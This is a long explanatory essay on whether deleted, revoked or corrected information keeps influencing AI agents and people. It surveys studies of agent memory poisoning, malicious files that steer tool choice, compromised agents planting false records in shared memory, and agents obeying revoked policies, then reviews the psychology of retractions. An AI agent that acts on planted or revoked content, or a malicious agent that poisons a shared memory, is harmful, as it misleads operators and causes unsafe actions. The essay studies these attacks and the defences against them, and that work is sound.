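A secret counted as recoverable if the model could answer a multiple-choice question about it when given every surviving record connected with the secret. The models did much worse when they had to find those records through the agent's search. In a memory that stores each message separately, they answered only 8% to 11% of the questions after the third level of deletion, although 41% to 46% of the secrets were still recoverable. An agent that fails to answer may therefore still hold the evidence, and a differently worded question might retrieve it.

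That memory contains no summaries, so the evidence must have survived in the original messages. The search looks for messages that resemble the request to forget, but a message can help reveal a secret without resembling the request.

In one case, a user asks the agent to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. Inferring this requires four facts: that the company hired the firm, who owns the firm, whom the owner is married to, and what job that person has. Two messages support each fact, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of messages reveal the secret. Protecting it requires deleting both messages for at least one fact.

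The top twenty search results included only two of these eight messages, and they supported different facts. The model deleted both, which left 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 ways to work out the secret. The top thirty included another message whose deletion would have removed one of the four facts entirely, but the model didn't pick it. The model deleted both messages about the marriage only when it could choose from the top fifty.

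Across a larger group of 144 secrets, searching more candidate messages also helped more than deleting more of them. With one of the models, deleting ten messages chosen from twenty candidates left 52% of the secrets recoverable, and deleting all twenty left 51%. Deleting ten chosen from sixty candidates left 40%.

When the researchers checked their design, a model could work out 96% to 99% of the secrets from the other messages alone, so most of what remains after the first level of deletion is not residual influence. In AfterDeleteBench, by contrast, the control agents recovered nothing. Zhang and colleagues also designed the messages to reveal the secrets, so we can't use MemCut to estimate how many real secrets could be recovered this way.

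### Removing text from the middle of a context

The same problem can arise within a single context, before the agent has saved anything to long-term memory. As a language model processes text, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (a word or part of a word). The model stores these in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each token it generates. Each token's entries depend on all the tokens before it.

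Suppose the context consists of a beginning, a bad passage and a remainder. Deleting the passage's cache entries leaves the entries for the remainder, which the model computed while the passage was still there. Keeping the entries for the beginning and recomputing those for the remainder without the passage gives the same cache as if the model had never read the passage.

Recomputation is expensive when a lot of text follows the passage. Computing L new entries after a beginning of P tokens requires

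L · P + L(L + 1)/2

comparisons between tokens, repeated many times across the model. If the beginning has 2,000 tokens and the remainder has 20,000, that is about 240 million comparisons. Computing new entries for a bad passage of 100 tokens takes only about 205,000.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *KVEraser*. They trained an adapter to replace the bad passage's entries with new ones that counteract the passage's effect on the rest of the cache. The other entries stay unchanged.

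In the simplest test of KVEraser, a long text gave two different numbers for the same label, and the researchers erased the first. With KVEraser, the model almost always gave only the second number, matching full recomputation in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the researchers instead deleted only the first number's own cache entries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly at most 3% of the time. In the same test with Qwen3-8B, the wrong answers often included numbers that matched neither of the two, so this crude deletion seems to have damaged the cache as well, and the failures weren't necessarily leaks of the erased number.

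KVEraser was less reliable on a more realistic problem. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a malicious file that told it to use the wrong software tool, then tried to remove the file's influence in 100 cases:

| Repair | Wrong tool chosen | Attacker's tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the file's cache entries | 72 | 53 |
| Tell the model to ignore the file | 38 | 38 |
| KVEraser | 14 | 14 |

The model chose the right tool more often with full recomputation than with KVEraser, but full recomputation took 10.7 times as long. In tests where the bad passage was misleading text in a long document, the model answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly with KVEraser. It again did better with full recomputation, which took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long.

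Even full recomputation fully removes the passage's influence only if the remaining text is free of it. If the model wrote a plan after reading the bad passage and that plan remains in the text, recomputation processes the same plan again, so the agent would have to write a new one.

### Leaking a secret and acting on a false instruction

Asking an agent to repeat deleted text is a good test for leaked secrets, which do harm as soon as the wrong person learns them. But a false instruction does harm only when the agent acts on it, and the test can miss this. The agent might lose the instruction's text and still follow a plan based on it, or keep the text in a record marked as revoked and behave correctly.

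Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MEMSECBENCH*, studied actions directly. They illustrate the danger with a supplier's document that gives temporary payment details, valid until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date, and in July it sends a payment to the old account. Their benchmark has 310 cases of malicious content entering an agent's memory, each tested with 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average:

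- in 84.2% of cases, the malicious content stayed in memory;
- in 76.1%, the agent also recalled it during a later, ordinary task;
- in 53.7%, the agent also let it guide its decisions;
- in 50.3%, the agent also caused the harm the attacker wanted.

The largest drop is between recalling the content and using it. Agents didn't follow the content in about three out of ten cases where they recalled it, so searching an agent's memory for bad instructions would overstate how often the agent acts on them.

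The researchers also asked agents with poisoned memories to repair them, using a general request that did not identify the malicious content. These are the average results:

| | All necessary good memories kept | Some good memories lost |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Malicious content still there | 6.4% | 7.3% |

Agents removed the malicious content 86.3% of the time, but more than a third of those repairs also destroyed good memories. The share of attempts that removed the malicious content and kept the good memories ranged from 21% to 93% across 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and language model. The best and worst results came from the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agent software and language models, so the choice of memory system alone doesn't determine whether a repair will work.

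Chen and colleagues tested later actions and repairs on separate copies of each poisoned memory, so they did not test whether a repaired agent would stop acting on the malicious content. They ran each case only once per combination and had a language model judge most outcomes, though it agreed with human judges about 91% of the time.

Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues (2026) of agents that turn past experience into reusable procedures, called skills, and then learn new skills from their results. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the agents' lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

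## If a bad agent is expelled, do the others keep its conclusions?

When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can end up in the others' memories and decisions. An operator who finds a compromised agent can shut it down and erase its private memory, but the remaining agents may already have relied on what it told them.

Suppose a company has three agents that share a memory and choose equipment for a warehouse.

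1. The researcher reports that a new battery passed its fire test. In fact, the battery failed.
2. The planner reads the report and draws up a plan to install 200 of the batteries. It leaves out extra sprinklers because it expects no fire.
3. The reviewer checks the plan against the shared memory, finds the researcher's report there and approves the plan.
4. The software stores a log entry: "Battery installation approved after review."
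5. The operator discovers that someone has tampered with the researcher, shuts it down and erases its private memory.

| Where | What remains | How easily a search would connect it to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The report, if it is still in the planner's context, and the plan | The report is easy to find, but the missing sprinklers are not |
| Reviewer | The approval and the reasons for it | Only if the reasons mention the report |
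| Shared memory | The report, the plan and the log entry | The log entry doesn't mention the researcher or the fire test |
| An agent added later | Nothing until it searches the shared memory | It may find only the log entry |

The false finding now looks better supported than when the researcher first reported it, because a plan and an approval agree with it. But both depend on the researcher's report. Like the note about the pumps, the approval should stand only if other evidence supports it.

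Expelling the researcher agent stops it from sending more false reports or defending the one it already sent. An experiment has to remove the agent but leave its records in place to measure how much of the harm expulsion prevents.

### Does the harm depend on the agent staying?

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of three agents discussed multiple-choice questions over two rounds and then voted. Each team had a shared memory of ten earlier questions, and its software retrieved records of similar questions to help with the next one. In some runs, a malicious agent had planted false information in those records. The researchers then either kept that agent on the team for the final question or replaced it with an honest one. In the control runs, all three agents were honest and the memory had no planted information.

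The table shows how often the team switched to the wrong answer the attacker had chosen, on questions the control team got right. All the agents used gpt-5.4-nano. The simple memory stores whole discussions, while G-Memory, an existing system, organises them and extracts general lessons.

| Memory and type of question | Bad agent present, bad records | Bad agent replaced, bad records | Bad agent present, clean records |
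|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, reasoning | 32.5% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
| Simple, common misconceptions | 79.5% | 60.2% | 18.1% |
| Simple, medicine | 79.1% | 49.3% | 11.9% |
| G-Memory, reasoning | 22.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| G-Memory, common misconceptions | 34.2% | 13.9% | 25.3% |
| G-Memory, medicine | 39.5% | 18.4% | 10.5% |

The effect persists after the malicious agent is replaced, though it is weaker than when the agent stays. Roughly 60% to 75% of the effect remained with the simple memory, and a little under half remained with G-Memory.

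On the medical questions with the simple memory, replacing the bad agent recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The control team got 67% right, the team with the bad agent got 12%, and replacing that agent raised this to 31%.

The bad records usually did more harm than the agent's arguments. The difference was even clearer when the agents used Gemma4-31B, a larger model. The malicious agent could change at most 7.6% of the answers without the bad records, but 49% to 65% changed when the records were in the simple memory and the agent was gone.

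Ahn and Chang attribute this to the honest agents receiving the information as part of their own team's past success, not as one member's opinion. In one run with gpt-5.4-nano, an honest agent noted that there is no reliable evidence that Marie Antoinette ever said "Let them eat cake", but still chose her as the speaker because a record contained an instruction to do so.

The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the final question in advance and whose records competed with few others in such a small memory. It also tested only one later question, so it doesn't show whether the effect would fade.

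### What happens in larger networks

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, followed groups of agents over many rounds. They wrote 540 false claims and instructed some agents, the fabricators, to promote them. In each round, the other agents searched a simulated web, read messages from their neighbours and decided whether to accept the claim. They then updated their private memories. Those that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which other agents could find in the next round.

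Up to 96.0% of the honest agents accepted the fabricators' claims. When the researchers silenced the fabricators but left the articles and memories in place, acceptance barely declined. It also stayed high in a version where honest agents never published anything, so it didn't depend on honest agents' articles. Corrections aimed at the specific claims worked better than general precautions, but even the best result left acceptance at 27.8%, down from 84.4%.

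This experiment shows that silencing a source is not enough to remove its influence while its articles remain available. It doesn't show what would happen if the operator also deleted those articles. Some of the acceptance may not be due to the source's lingering influence, because 143 of the claims were highly plausible and an agent might have accepted them without persuasion.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) uses 120 stories in which an object moves from place to place and each agent sees only some of the moves. The honest agents' combined observations are always enough to work out where the object ended up. Each story has an honest version and a deceptive one, which differ only in that one agent gives a false account of the object's final location in the deceptive version. Any difference in the group's conclusions therefore comes from the lie. According to Yu and colleagues, the study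 shows that the false account can persist among honest agents after the deceiver leaves.

A full test of expulsion would remove the bad agent and everything it wrote, leave the other agents' memories alone, and compare the team over time with one that never included the bad agent. The studies described here don't do all of this, and Xu and colleagues note that early evidence on agents covers particular components but doesn't establish joint removal across them. So there is good evidence that expulsion fails when the agent's records remain, but little on how much influence would persist in the other agents' own conclusions if those records were gone. Designers of defences already assume that some influence would persist. *INFA-Guard* (2026) replaces the attacker and corrects the replies of agents it has influenced, and *PropGuard* (2026) repairs the source and then reruns later steps.

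### Marking a record as revoked

The operator of the battery team could also mark the researcher's report as no longer valid. Many memory systems do this instead of deleting old records, so that people can later check what the agents knew at a particular time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether agents stop acting on a record once someone has revoked it.

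The bad record in their study was an organisation's own outdated policy, not something an attacker had planted, so checking who wrote it would reveal nothing wrong. The researchers loaded five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) with an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors. In another, the old record was a direct instruction to grant access.

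An agent then queried the memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent saw the text of the records but not their dates or whether they were still valid. Each of nine models ran each scenario ten times, for 810 trials per version of the test.

None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case, and they failed in different ways:

- When cognee, langmem and mem0 received the new policy as ordinary text, they stored both policies and never recorded that the old one was invalid.
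- Zep recorded this in six of the nine scenarios but didn't pass the information on to the application using the memory.
- Graphiti made the information available but returned the old policy anyway. So did mem0 when the researchers turned off a filter that is on by default.

To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers wrote the records directly into the memory, with the old policy already marked as revoked where the system allowed it. Graphiti, and mem0 with its filter off, then returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. The researchers suggest this is because old policies tended to use more absolute wording, which the search ranks higher. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. They never took it in 2,430 control trials without the revoked policy in the context.

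More capable models were not consistently safer. Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and both extremes came from the cheaper, faster models. Asking the models to ignore outdated policies reduced the overall rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero.

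The filter needs a reliable mark, so for systems without one, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. When records had no dates, an early version relied on the order of the search results. In one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records when it can't determine which is older.

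#### A reviewer with the same memory

The battery team's reviewer should have been able to catch the mistake. Shen and colleagues tested this kind of check with three agents that shared a Graphiti memory. The executor carried out a task, the reviewer answered a separate question about what the policy required, and the planner answered a question about the next request. The reviewer never saw the executor's proposal, so it couldn't simply approve it.

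| Condition | Executor unsafe | Reviewer unsafe when the executor was | All three unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor's decision not stored | 44.4% | 81.7% | 34.3% |
| Executor's decision stored | 43.7% | 96.3% | 41.6% |
| Revoked records filtered from every search | 0% | – | 0% |

Most of the agreement between the executor and the reviewer came from the old policy, which both had read. When the executor chose safely and its decision wasn't stored, the reviewer chose unsafely in only 14 of 450 runs, so the two tended to fail on the same cases. Storing the executor's decision raised the reviewer's agreement with an unsafe executor by about 15 percentage points. Even if an operator had removed the executor before the review, the reviewer would still have found the old policy and any stored executor decision in the memory.

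#### When a conclusion becomes a new record

The filter worked in this test because it was on from the start, so the executor never made an unsafe decision for the others to find. In a real incident, an operator would probably turn the filter on only after the executor had made such a decision.

Shen and colleagues tested the late repair by letting a first agent act on the old policy and storing its decision. They then gave related tasks to three new agents, one after another, with the filter on. The filter removed the old policy from the search results but left the decision, which was a current record and had not been flagged.

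When the researchers wrote the decision directly into the memory, the three new agents acted unsafely in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of cases. The same filter had reduced these rates to zero when the memory contained no decision.

The problem was much smaller when Graphiti processed the decision in its usual way. It stored only 43 of 358 decisions and automatically marked 21 of those as outdated. The new agents acted unsafely in 7.5%, 7.8% and 12.8% of cases. In the 22 cases where a decision remained in memory as a current record, the next agent acted unsafely 19 times. The risk therefore depends on what the software keeps. A company that deliberately logs every decision, as the battery team does, is closer to the direct version of the test.

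The researchers also gave agents imitation tools that recorded attempts to use them but had no real effect. The first agent used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A second agent, asked an ordinary question about operations, repeated the action in 42 of those 62 runs. With the filter on, it did so in 13 of the 62. Some of those 13 may not have come from the stored decision, because a first agent protected by the filter still used a dangerous tool in 8 of 360 runs.

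### Editing false details out of what agents wrote

If the other agents have repeated a false claim in their own writing, the operator could edit out the claim and keep the rest. *When Generated Information Returns*, published in October 2026, tested this with model-written news articles. In each round, two writers read twelve items and wrote short articles for a general audience. Six of the items gave a false account of an event and two gave the correct one.

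The study first fed the writers' own articles back to them. By the fifth round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 when outside material replaced the earlier articles. But only 14 of the 92 endorsed it, compared with 22 of the 85. The writers had become more likely to present the claim as something other people were saying, which still passed it on to the next writer.

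The editing test replaced the false detail in an earlier article with a vague phrase. One article reported that most community posts placed a NASA briefing in Houston, when it was actually in Washington. The edited version said only that they placed it "in one location". A model that read the edited version still wrote that most posts placed the briefing in Houston.

Across twelve facts, editing the history made almost no difference. The complete false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 later articles when the history was unedited and in 36 of 48 when it was edited. A repeat gave 36 of 48 in both conditions. When a second model judged the same articles, the counts were 38 unedited and 34 edited in the first test, and 34 unedited and 35 edited in the repeat.

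The writers were still reading outside sources that contained the false details, so the details may not have returned from traces in the edited articles. The test was also weaker than it sounds, because only 28 of the 60 earlier articles in the wider experiment, which covered fifteen facts, had a detail that could be edited under its rules. Editing did work in one case, where a model repeated a false quotation in both of its articles before the edit and in neither afterwards. A repeat of the test gave the same result.

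For the battery team, deleting the fire-test result from the plan may achieve little if the planner can still find the researcher's report elsewhere.

### How long a planted norm lasts among people

Psychologists ran a similar experiment with people in 1961. A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people disagree about how far. Jacobs and Campbell put confederates, who secretly worked for them, into groups that had to estimate the distance aloud. The confederates gave greatly exaggerated estimates, and the real participants went along with them. After each round, the experimenters replaced one member with a newcomer until all the confederates had gone, and then continued replacing the real participants.

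*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that the exaggeration lasted about four or five replacements after the last confederate left. The estimates then tended to return to those of control groups that had never included a confederate. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues) describes the decline as gradual.

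A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each new generation keeps a fraction w of the previous generation's exaggeration, and E₀ is the exaggeration when the last confederate leaves. After n generations, what remains is

Eₙ = wⁿ · E₀

How much of the exaggeration remains depends on w, which measures how much each newcomer relies on the group. For illustration, after five generations, 8% remains if w is 0.6 and 90% remains if w is 0.98.

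The setting can change this too. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a later version of the experiment by Zucker (1977), in which groups passed on the exaggerated estimates more faithfully when the instructions emphasised that participants belonged to an organisation.

The agents in the studies above showed less sign of returning to normal. Acceptance barely fell in the networks that Yu and colleagues studied, and unsafe actions did not decline across the three new agents that found a directly stored decision. Those tests were short and used different tasks, so they don't prove that agents generally recover more slowly than people. But there is a plausible reason they might. Everyone who joined Jacobs and Campbell's groups could look at the light for themselves, and what they saw pulled their estimates back towards normal. A new agent on the battery team can't watch the fire test, so it has to rely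 on the log unless someone gives it the real results.

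## Why do people keep using information they know was retracted?

When information turns out to be wrong, the usual remedy is a retraction, a statement that people should no longer rely on it. The information can't be deleted from a person's memory, so the person has to remember not to use it, much as when an agent's record is marked as revoked but not deleted. People often keep using the information even when they remember the retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

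### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a fire story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised in 1988. For *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave a version of it to 64 students. Later researchers mostly build on their longer 1994 article.

The students read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, one to a page, without turning back. The control group read in the fifth message that a storage closet was empty. The other two groups read in that message that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read a correction in the sixth message, saying that the closet had been empty, and the other read it in the twelfth.

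The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten of the questions required them to draw conclusions, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" These are the average numbers per student:

| | Never told about the paint and gas | Corrected at once | Corrected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit carelessly stored paint and gas | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
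| Other reasonable answers, such as burning stationery | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Mentions of the paint or gas cylinders | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The control group never saw the false claim, so the difference between its column and the other two measures the claim's residual influence. On the ten questions, the retracted claim accounts for two or three extra answers per student. Everyone who received the correction late recalled it, as did 91% of those who received it immediately. The pattern was the same when the few who didn't recall it were left out, so forgetting doesn't explain the effect.

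Johnson and Seifert conclude that people go back to the retracted claim itself when they need to explain something, as well as relying on any conclusions they drew from it before the correction and failed to undo. The group corrected at once had little time to draw such conclusions, and the correction came before they read about the features of the fire that the paint and gas could explain. They still relied on the false claim about as much as the other group. In an agent's memory, the closest parallel would be a revoked record that the search still returns, rather than an old summary that nobody deleted.

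The effect varies a good deal between studies. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, note that a correction did not significantly reduce mentions of the false cause in the 1994 study. In their own four online experiments with the warehouse story, which had 476 participants, a correction significantly reduced these mentions in two.

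How often people keep using retracted information also depends on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 65% of the people who read the warehouse story with a plain correction acknowledged the correction and still used the false cause at least once. With a story about a van crash, only 22% did. The warehouse fire is therefore a poor guide to how common the effect is in general. Experiments on impressions of people, such as whether a man called John had an affair, have given mixed results, according to *Did he or didn't he?*.

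Johnson and Seifert also cite related findings that don't involve news stories. Carretta and Moreland (1983) found that inadmissible evidence affected jurors' judgements even though the jurors remembered being told to disregard it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) studied what psychologists call belief perseverance. They found that discredited information about people's success at social tasks kept influencing how those people judged themselves and how others judged them.

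### Retracting a coloured ball

It is hard to say how much a reader should change their mind after a retraction in a story. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) used a game with an exact right answer.

A box holds five balls. One is the truth ball, which is equally likely to be yellow or blue. The other four are noise balls, two yellow and two blue. The player sees the colour of each ball drawn, but not whether it is the truth ball, and the ball then goes back in the box. The player has to estimate the chance that the truth ball is yellow.

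If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow. If it is blue, only two are. After one yellow draw, the chance that the truth ball is yellow is therefore

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Now suppose the player learns that this draw was a noise ball. Noise balls are yellow half the time whatever the colour of the truth ball, so the draw is no longer evidence of anything, and the chance goes back to 0.5. If the player instead sees a second draw, and it is blue, the chance also goes back to 0.5:

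(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.5

The retraction and the blue draw should therefore change the player's estimate by the same amount.

In the actual experiment, players first saw two draws. In each of the next two steps, the computer either drew another ball or picked an earlier draw at random and revealed whether it had been the truth ball or noise. The main version had 366 players, who each played 32 rounds and could earn more for accurate estimates. Including the variations, 1,212 people took part.

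A new draw moved the players' estimates by 7.4 percentage points on average. An equivalent retraction moved them 3.7 points less, so it was about half as effective. After the retraction, the estimates still differed by 3.2 points from those of players who had never seen the retracted draw, and this difference is the residual influence. Measured in log odds, the retraction was about 55% less effective than the draw.

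*Learning versus Unlearning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reported a lower figure, with people moving about one-third less after a retraction. The main experiment has since been repeated with new players, but the old and new groups gave very similar estimates, so the higher figure probably reflects a change in how the researchers calculated it.

Misunderstanding the game doesn't seem to explain the result, which was at least as strong among players who answered every question about the rules correctly on the first try.

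### Explanations for the effect

One explanation is that readers keep using the paint and gas because, without them, they have nothing to explain the explosions. This fits the finding that corrections often work better when they supply another cause. However, a result from Connor Desai and Reimers is evidence against this explanation. One of their groups never read the original claim, only a correction stating that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. These readers had no chance to build a story around the claim before learning that it was false, yet they used it about as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction.

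That result suggests that having the paint and gas in mind is enough to bring them into people's answers, but it isn't decisive. The correction was the thirteenth of fifteen messages, so readers already knew most of what needed explaining and may have settled on the only cause anyone had mentioned.

People may also store the correction but fail to retrieve it when they need it. In one of Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments, only 23% of the people who had read a plain correction chose the right answer to a multiple-choice question about what had been in the closet before the fire. Corrections also seem to work less well when they come some time after the false claim, according to *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019), a review of 32 studies. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because players in the ball game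 could see all the earlier draws on the screen, along with a label on the one that was noise.

Familiarity may be another reason. People tend to believe statements they have encountered before, so a correction that repeats a false claim might strengthen it. The evidence is mixed. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective when people have already encountered the claim several times, which is consistent with this explanation. But repeating the claim within the correction seems to help. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-tracking study of people reading invented news, found that an explicit reminder of the original claim made it less influential, perhaps because readers noticed the contradiction.

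Some people may not believe the retraction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, and better when the correction fits the audience's worldview. This explanation is less plausible for the warehouse story, where the correction comes from a police investigator, and it makes little sense for the ball game, where the computer's announcements are always true.

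Gonçalves and colleagues argue that retractions are harder to reason about than ordinary evidence. A yellow draw is direct evidence that the truth ball is yellow. Learning that a draw was noise is not, on its own, evidence for either colour. The player has to combine it with the colour of that draw, then work out what to believe without that draw.

Several results support this. Players took about 10% longer over a retraction than over an equivalent draw, and their estimates were less accurate and more variable. Retractions in general were 50% to 55% less effective than a new draw, but the gap was 35% to 40% when the latest draw was retracted and players only had to return to their previous estimate. Players also responded less to new draws that came after a retraction, although the 2021 version of the paper reported the opposite.

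The ball game shows that people underuse retractions even when they have no story to keep intact, nothing to remember and no reason for distrust. But the difficulty of the reasoning doesn't easily explain why readers kept using the false cause so much more often in the warehouse story than in the van crash, since both corrections require them to do much the same thing. The other explanations probably matter more for that difference.

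### When it is reasonable to keep some of the belief

Outside the ball game example, a retraction may itself be wrong. Suppose a reader of the warehouse story thinks there is a 10% chance that the first message was right and the correction wrong. The reader also thinks that if the paint and gas were there, there is a 70% chance they caused the fire. The reader should then give them a 7% chance of being the cause (0.1 × 0.7), while someone who had never heard of them would hardly consider them. This difference fits the definition of residual influence, even though neither reader has made a mistake.

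How much a retraction should change a belief also depends on how someone chose what to retract. Suppose a player in the ball game has seen two yellow draws, which puts the chance of a yellow truth ball at 0.69, and then learns that the first draw was noise. If the computer picked that draw at random, the chance falls to 0.6. But suppose the computer looks for a noise ball to expose, and picks one at random if it finds two. If both draws were noise, it had only a 50% chance of exposing the first. If the second draw was the truth ball, it had to expose the first. Exposing the first draw therefore makes it more likely that the second was the truth ball, so the chance of a yellow truth ball falls only to about 0.67.

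Journals and newspapers usually retract what someone has found to be wrong, not a random sample of what they publish. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that rational people can therefore appear to still be influenced by retracted information in some experiments. In their own experiments, the computer made its selection at random and the players knew it, so the players' failure to fully disregard retracted information was an error.

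### How large is the effect?

The averages published in meta-analyses of these experiments look contradictory, partly because they compare different groups. In a hypothetical experiment where people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 10, those who never heard it average 2, those who only heard it average 8, and those who heard it and then read a correction average 5.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), replying to a critique of their work, distinguish two measures. The correction effect is the difference between people who heard only the false claim (8 points here) and people who also received a correction (5), so it is 3 points. The persistence effect is the difference between people who received a correction (5) and people who never heard the claim (2), which is also 3 points. A large correction effect shows that corrections help, but only the persistence effect measures how much influence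 the claim still has after a correction.

To combine studies that use different scales, researchers often calculate d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). *Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, reported large effects for both correction (d = 1.14 to 1.33) and the persistence of misinformation after correction (d = 0.75 to 1.06).

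Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, which appeared online in 2019 and is often dated 2020, has 6,527 participants. Its main result is a correlation of −0.05, only just statistically significant, which shows that corrections on average fall slightly short of removing the claim's effect. A correlation r converts to d roughly as follows:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

This gives a d of about 0.1, ignoring the sign. It measures what remains after a correction, so the right comparison is with 0.75 to 1.06. Comparing it with 1.14 to 1.33 would wrongly suggest that corrections hardly work.

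The choice of groups can't explain the large gap that remains. The choice of studies may explain some of it, given how much results differ between two stories in a single experiment. Publication bias may also contribute. Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers who study persistence are less likely to publish results when little of the false belief persists, and they report similar biases in the studies in the 2017 meta-analysis. If so, the 2017 figure for persistence is probably too high.

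Another dispute concerns false claims about science. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín combined the two measures by counting persistence as negative. In the example above, this would give zero (3 − 3), even though the correction removed half of the false belief. For scientific claims, they found a combined effect of d = 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

Butler and colleagues (2025) objected that combining the measures had misled people into thinking that such corrections don't work. They found this misreading in 18 of 52 later papers, while Chan and Albarracín count six. Chan and Albarracín defend the combined figure, arguing that only 28% of the experiments measured both effects and that the publication biases in the two kinds of study roughly cancel out. But they also report the correction effect separately, and it is clearly above zero (d = 0.39). The combined figure is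 little use for judging how much influence is left, because a strong correction of a strong false belief can produce the same value as a weak correction of a weak one.

The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

### Citing retracted research

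Scientists have a formal system for retractions, with published notices and a public database of more than 45,000 retracted articles, but many of these articles are still cited. Gonçalves and colleagues looked at the ten most cited retracted articles in the database as of October 2023. Seven had gained more than a hundred citations since their retraction, and two of the other three had been retracted only that year.

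*The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor) describes the case of Scott Reuben, an American anaesthesiologist who invented the data for clinical trials of painkillers. Journals retracted at least 21 of his articles, which other researchers had by then cited almost 1,200 times. A later study found that in 2014 researchers were still regularly citing about half of them, and only a quarter of the citing articles clearly mentioned the retraction. Cor and Sood (2018) studied retracted papers more widely and found that 91% of citations after a retraction approved of the original research.

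A scientist who cites a retracted paper may never have seen the notice, and a citation is only indirect evidence of belief, so these figures don't show that scientists know about a retraction and ignore it. Chan, Jones and Albarracín (2017) also found, in *Countering False Beliefs*, that retraction notices often fail to make clear that a published finding is no longer valid.

LaCroix and colleagues built a computer model to see whether false beliefs could last just because retractions don't reach everyone. It works like this:

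1. One person in a group holds a false belief and another knows of its retraction. Nobody else has heard of either.
2. In each round, two people who know each other meet at random.
3. The false belief always passes to someone who has heard nothing.
4. The retraction passes only to someone who holds the false belief, because it would be of no interest to anyone else.

In the model, everyone who hears the retraction accepts it at once, which leaves out all the psychology of the warehouse fire. The false belief still spreads widely before the retraction catches up. On average, it peaked at 40% of people in groups of 10 and 90% in groups of 1,000. If people never stop sharing what they know, the false belief eventually dies out.

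A false belief may persist indefinitely after a retraction if people share only fresh news. In a group of 100 where everyone kept passing on what they had heard for 400 rounds, the retraction largely replaced the false belief. When they stopped sharing after 100 rounds, the retraction did not spread, and those who held the false belief kept it.

A very early retraction spreads slowly, because few people hold the false belief and so few are interested in hearing that it is wrong. In groups of 100, delaying the retraction by up to 200 rounds made almost no difference to how long people held the belief, and under some conditions a later retraction worked better.

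Retractions also worked better in the model when they came from the person who had started the false belief. Walter and Tukachinsky found the same in experiments with real people, who may find an admission of error more convincing than a stranger's correction. In the model, the effect probably occurs because the original source is close to the people who heard the claim first. Trust can't explain it there, since everyone in the model believes every retraction.

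## What makes a correction stick?

A correction can fail in several ways. People may not believe it, or they may believe it and later forget it. They may also believe and remember it but still use the false claim when they reason about something else. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix the others, so it matters whether an experiment measured belief, memory or later reasoning.

### A replacement explanation or a specific warning

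Psychologists at the University of Western Australia tested two remedies in an experiment described in Scientific American's *Lingering Lies*. They gave 125 students 14 short messages about a minibus accident. The fourth message said that the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. Later messages were consistent with this, such as a report that uninjured passengers had trouble climbing an embankment.

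There were five groups of 25 students. One group never read a correction. The other four read in the eleventh message that the passengers were not elderly, and three of these had some extra help:

- One group read in the same message that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party.
- One group had read a general warning before the story, saying that the media sometimes don't check facts before publishing them.
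- One group had read a specific warning before the story. It explained that people keep relying on information after a retraction, gave two examples, and asked the students not to rely on outdated information.

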